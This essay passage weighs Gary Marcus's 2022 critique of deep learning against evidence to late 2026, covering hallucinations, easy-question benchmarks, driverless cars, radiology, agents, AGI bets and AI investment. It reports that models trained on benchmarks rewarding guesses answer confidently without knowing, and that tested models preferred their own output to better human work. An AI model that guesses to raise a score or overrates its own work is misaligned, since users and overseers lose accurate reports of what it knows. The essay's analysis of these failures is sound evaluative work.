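Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random, plausible falsehoods. The model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods then satisfies

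falsehood rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible falsehoods) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. The last two terms are often small. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the model can't distinguish real birthdays from false ones, it will therefore produce false ones.

No one can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, because there is no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. This is because the number of facts that appear only once is a good guide to how many never appeared at all.

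A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt penalties like this, because they think adding a few hallucination tests won't change what companies train for.

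Their argument weakens Marcus's diagnosis, since it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular type of network. A person who had to name a stranger's birthday would get it wrong too. But missing facts don't explain every false statement. Kalai and colleagues also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered two or three. Everything needed to answer was in the question, so this error is much closer to what Marcus had in mind.

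A subject's rarity also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any confident description of one is invented. The models treated these concepts much like real but rare ones. This is a problem in medicine and law, where specialist terms are common and users often can't spot a mistake. It's also a version of Marcus's complaint about outliers, applied to rare words instead of rare traffic situations.

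Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

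Each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. If two models each got 70 out of 100 questions right, one with a rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers and decline 12 times, while one with a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer and decline 29 times. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, so the rate is only useful alongside accuracy.

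The gap suggests that guessing depends a lot on how a company trains its models, roughly as Kalai and colleagues would predict. It also weakens the excuse that public benchmarks are to blame for a high rate, because Google and OpenAI face the same ones.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The closest modern counterpart to Gato's captions is a benchmark of questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

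The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variations, the average fell to 85.8%. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The weaker models did far worse, and one scored less than 19% on the strict measure.

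For the top five models, the problem was mostly inconsistency, because they could solve something in every group at least once. This is what Marcus meant by "getting AI to be reliable". The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because it included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd.

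Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Neither benchmark measures how often a current model would invent a batter in a photograph of a pitcher, but both show that models still have trouble reading pictures accurately, more than four years after Gato.

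### Do the fixes count?

In June 2022, Marcus and Scott Alexander were already arguing about what such errors mean. Alexander pointed out that newer GPT models had fixed most of the errors on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied, as quoted on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2022), that he saw no sign that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He thought the models had simply seen more and longer sequences of words, and said that he and Ernest Davis still found them "very easy" to break.

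Alexander was right about the listed errors, but the best reply is that fixing them doesn't show that the next list of errors will be shorter. For example, when Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small, several models did dramatically worse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the study in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, whom de Freitas had cited in 2022 as an advocate of scaling, and who now says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

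Another weakness of Marcus's position is that no improvement could refute it as long as someone can find one more error. The testable part is his claim that models are "very easy to break", which is much less true for text than it was when he wrote. Kelly and colleagues needed a filter to find easy questions that models got wrong, and the best models now answer nearly all of those correctly. If models lack any real grasp of the world, as Marcus claims, he also needs to explain how they produce new mathematics. His position holds up better for pictures and obscure facts, where errors are still easy to find.

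### Who gets credit for the calculator

In his interview with Hoffmann, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with classical AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. He compared the two to fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and said the human mind uses both. Leading models now write and run computer code, which is explicit symbol manipulation. Marcus claims this as vindication too, arguing that the industry has quietly adopted his approach.

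Marcus has a good case. PAL found that much of the benefit came from actually running the program. Lean mattered even more to the Riemann proof, whose written versions, according to Torres, ran to more than 250,000 pages. It's hard to imagine people trusting an argument that long without a mechanical check.

But the network still determines when to run a program, generates the code and processes the output. That fits de Freitas's view of symbols as tools for large networks. Marcus wanted researchers to build symbols into AI, but they have done something closer to giving a network the same software that programmers and mathematicians already use.

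Networks can also develop some orderly procedures internally. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studied four models with no special training in arithmetic, three of them less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. All four got at least 98.5% of simple additions and subtractions right. Without being designed to, they also handled different digit positions along separate internal pathways, even when their vocabulary treated a number like 147 as a single unit. This supports de Freitas, but GPT-5 scored 14.2% on long multiplication at its lowest reasoning setting, which suggests that a network still needs written working or a program for long numbers.

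## Driverless cars, radiology, digital agents and investment

Most of the AI errors Marcus describes were harmless, but one could have killed someone. A Tesla drove straight towards a worker carrying a stop sign in the middle of the road and slowed down only when the driver intervened.

### The stop sign

Marcus told this story several times in spring 2022, and his versions differ. In his March essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the car was in "so-called 'Full Self Driving Mode'" and recognised neither the sign nor the worker partly hidden behind it. In Scientific American, the car was "on autopilot" and could recognise the worker and the sign separately.

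The example's relevance depends on which software the car was running. Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance, mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving is also meant to handle city streets and stop signs, though the driver has to supervise it. A car on Autopilot would have driven past an ordinary stop sign on a pole too, so we could learn nothing from its failure about unusual situations. The example supports Marcus only if the Nautilus version is right.

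In an April interview, *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2022), Marcus explained the error. He said Tesla's software had learned from pictures of people and of stop signs, but not of people carrying stop signs. A human driver who had never seen someone carrying a stop sign would still know what the sign is for, and would stop. Marcus thought the software had no concept of the sign's purpose and had only learned to associate a kind of object in a kind of place with a kind of response.

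But Tesla had already collected examples of hand-held stop signs. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI team, showed some in a talk in early 2020, along with other odd stop signs. That April, Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* (2020) described an owner's recording of a car slowing to a full stop for a person holding a stop sign. So Marcus was probably wrong that this combination lay outside the training data. The software seems to have handled it sometimes but not always, which is more a problem of reliability than of novelty.

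In June 2024 Futurism reported on another example, a video of a 20-minute drive with version 12.4.1 of Full Self-Driving. The drive went mostly well until the car met a road worker with a stop sign. The car steered left as if to go around the worker, then stopped on the yellow centre line while the worker repeatedly waved it away. The driver took over when another car came around the bend. This time the car did stop, so it had presumably recognised something. But it failed to interpret the worker's gestures, a task closer to what Marcus meant by understanding than recognising a stop sign is.

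These are single clips that people posted because something remarkable happened in them, so they can't give us a failure rate.

### Driverless cars

Marcus's claim that companies had "never delivered" driverless cars was already too strong in 2022. Waymo, which like DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Marcus acknowledged to Hendrix that something like this might work "in Arizona, in good weather, on roads that have been well mapped". He doubted what engineers call level 5, a car that can take you anywhere without your involvement. In his open letter of May 2022, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he "absolutely" guaranteed that Tesla would not ship level 5 cars that year or the next. He was right, and Waymo's service isn't level 5 either, since it runs only in areas the company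 has chosen and prepared.

Marcus's pessimism about driverless cars seemed right for a while. He later pointed out that companies scaled back their promises at the end of 2022, when the driverless car company Argo closed down. In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. Marcus noted in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that within about a week one car was stuck in wet concrete and ten more had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

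Waymo kept growing, though, and gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. Tesla started a much smaller robotaxi service in Austin that June, initially with an employee in the passenger seat.

The best-known comparison with human drivers is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo researchers led the study, and the figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. But the differences are so large that it's hard to see how the choice of benchmark could explain all of them.

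Still, the cars do fail on scenes that people find simple. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet's software because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. An American school bus has a stop sign on an arm that folds out from its side, so this was another case of a stop sign in an unusual place. In his letter to Musk, Marcus had compared building driverless cars to "a giant game of whack-a-mole", and the repeated fixes are a fair example.

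Marcus expected such failures to keep driverless cars off the market, and they haven't. Because most miles are ordinary, a car that never gets drunk, tired or distracted can have a lower crash rate than human drivers even if it handles rare situations worse. Waymo also limits where its cars go and has staff who can give remote guidance when a car has trouble. Marcus complained in 2023 that every self-driving vehicle on public roads still needed a human on board or watching from afar, which is a good reason not to call the cars fully autonomous, though passengers don't need them to be.

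### Radiology

The most famous promise of automated radiologists came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016, according to Nautilus, that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Two reasons he mentioned were that a system could mistake dirt on an image for something medically important, and that most systems looked only at the image, ignoring the notes on the patient's history.

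Radiology also had one narrow exception to "never delivered". In spring 2022, shortly before the essay, the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European approval for ChestLink, which reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to people. This is a sensible way to handle outliers, because the system only has to detect that a case isn't routine.

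General-purpose AI models were still well behind radiologists on difficult cases in 2025. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 hard cases to radiologists, trainees and several AI models. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, reportedly reached 51% about two months later.

Specialised systems have done best alongside people. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk and highlighted suspicious areas (Hernström et al., 2025). Radiologists who used it found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than those who worked in the usual way. The result matches the consensus Marcus had described in Nautilus, that humans and machines "complement each other's strengths".

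Demand for radiologists has also risen. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Reading images is only part of the job, and doctors tend to order more scans when reading gets faster. Employment is therefore a poor measure of what the software can do, but it does show that following Hinton's advice would have caused a shortage.

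### Digital agents

In 2022, Marcus was most clearly right about all-purpose digital agents, since nobody could buy one that worked. But in early 2025 he wrote that his Nautilus essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of such agents because it uses real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

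That is a very large improvement in 13 months, and it's no longer reasonable to say that agents haven't been delivered. But clients who used Fable 5.2 for these projects would still be disappointed more often than not.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found a similar gap. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular problem for an agent that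 has to check its own work.

A few tasks at one organisation can't represent office work in general, and Epoch's standard is high. Still, these weaknesses are quite different from the ones in Marcus's essay. An agent that sticks with its first idea shows poor judgement, as many junior employees do, but hardly any person asked to draw a horse riding an astronaut would put the astronaut on the horse.

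### Marcus's own tests for AGI

Marcus has been more willing than most critics to say what would prove him wrong. In his letter to Musk, he listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Others joined in and the stake rose to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus announced in Fortune, but Musk never replied. In June 2024, Marcus clarified that a single system has to pass all three. This fits the idea of general intelligence, though it also makes the bet harder for him to lose.

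His second bet did find a taker in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), the two agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies *p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000, so *p* is about 91%.

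Four tests appear on both lists.

| Test | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the plot and characters of a new film | 2027 and 2029 | Uncertain, since models still misread pictures |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | 2027 and 2029 | Probably close |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 2027 and 2029 | The length is no obstacle, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
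| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | 2027 and 2029 | Very close, perhaps met |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2029 | Not met |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | 2027 | Uncertain |
| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | 2027 | Plausible for models that rarely guess |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 2027 | Plausible where software checks every citation |
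| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little human help | 2027 | No recognised example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little human help | 2027 | No recognised example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | 2027 | Arguable, given the results in mathematics |

Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published on 2 September 2026, put the number of the ten that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That was already hard to defend for novels, and has since become harder to defend for proofs. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly pass the proof test, because the test requires a system that can convert any proof from the literature, and Claude had a mathematician's guidance. But a system that can help write that proof is probably close to passing.

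How many of the tests AI meets by 2027 depends largely on how the judges interpret words like "reliably" and "arbitrary". No number of successes can quite show that a system is reliable, because one failure is enough to argue that it isn't. Few of the tests will be met if the judges read them as Marcus does, but several probably will be if they ask whether AI does these things about as well as a competent person.

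The bet also favours Marcus because three of its ten tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage needs eight, so he would lose even if AI passed the other seven. Hardly any human could pass eight of these tasks, so a win for Marcus would not show that AI falls short of his own definition of AGI. Cooking is a much better test of that, and Marcus has a strong case there. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that no deployed humanoid robot comes anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity.

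Forecasters seem to have noticed the difference between the bets. In a January 2025 snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave AI a 96% chance of passing more than two of Marcus's 2029 tests before 2030.

Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and he added that he wouldn't be shocked if the number was zero. *2025 in AI predictions* is a round-up that lists this forecast. It also covers Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which it rates "mostly false". Musk has since said that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

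### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think the argument is over because AGI already exists, which is a different reason from de Freitas's. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature. They argued that we shouldn't require a machine to be perfect or to know every field before we credit it with general intelligence, since we don't require that of people.

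I would expect Marcus to object that this leaves out reliability.

Marcus's definition of AGI in his letter to Musk requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He reports that Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term, was happy with it. The Scientific American definition mentions flexibility and resourcefulness but not reliability, although Marcus complains about unreliability throughout the essay.

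The two sides agree about most of the facts but judge general intelligence differently. Chen and colleagues judge it by breadth, and today's models have more breadth than any person. Marcus considers a system's worst performance as well as its best, and Epoch's results show that the models' performance is still uneven. By his definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, but it looked much nearer than "likely decades away".

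### The money

Marcus told VentureBeat in 2022 that people had invested heavily in AI on an unsound premise, and that talk of imminent AGI made the problem worse. In the essay, he predicted that investment would dry up if AI stayed unreliable and kept failing on outliers.

Investment in AI has grown sharply instead. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93% of it came from data centres. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report in The Verge that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in August.

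Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, so it is direct evidence that investment hasn't dried up, but much weaker evidence that the investment will pay off. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. Some of the money is still coming in "on promise", as Marcus had written.

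Marcus's forecast that investment would dry up if AI remained unreliable is hard to score, because it can fail only if AI remains unreliable and investment doesn't dry up. The condition seems to hold, since even the best models still make mistakes on easy questions when asked repeatedly, so by his forecast the money should be drying up. But he never said how reliable AI would have to be. A supporter of scaling could argue that the remaining problems are small enough that the condition no longer holds, which would, oddly, rescue the forecast whatever investors did.

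He also gave no deadline, but it would be too generous to count a crash in 2030 as a success for his forecast. Investors have had more than four years to lose patience with unreliable AI, and they have instead put in far more money. The most likely reason is that customers will pay for a tool that makes mistakes if checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves, a possibility Marcus's forecast left little room for. Too much debt or disappointing profits could still cause a crash, but the crash would support his reasoning only if unreliability had kept profits down.
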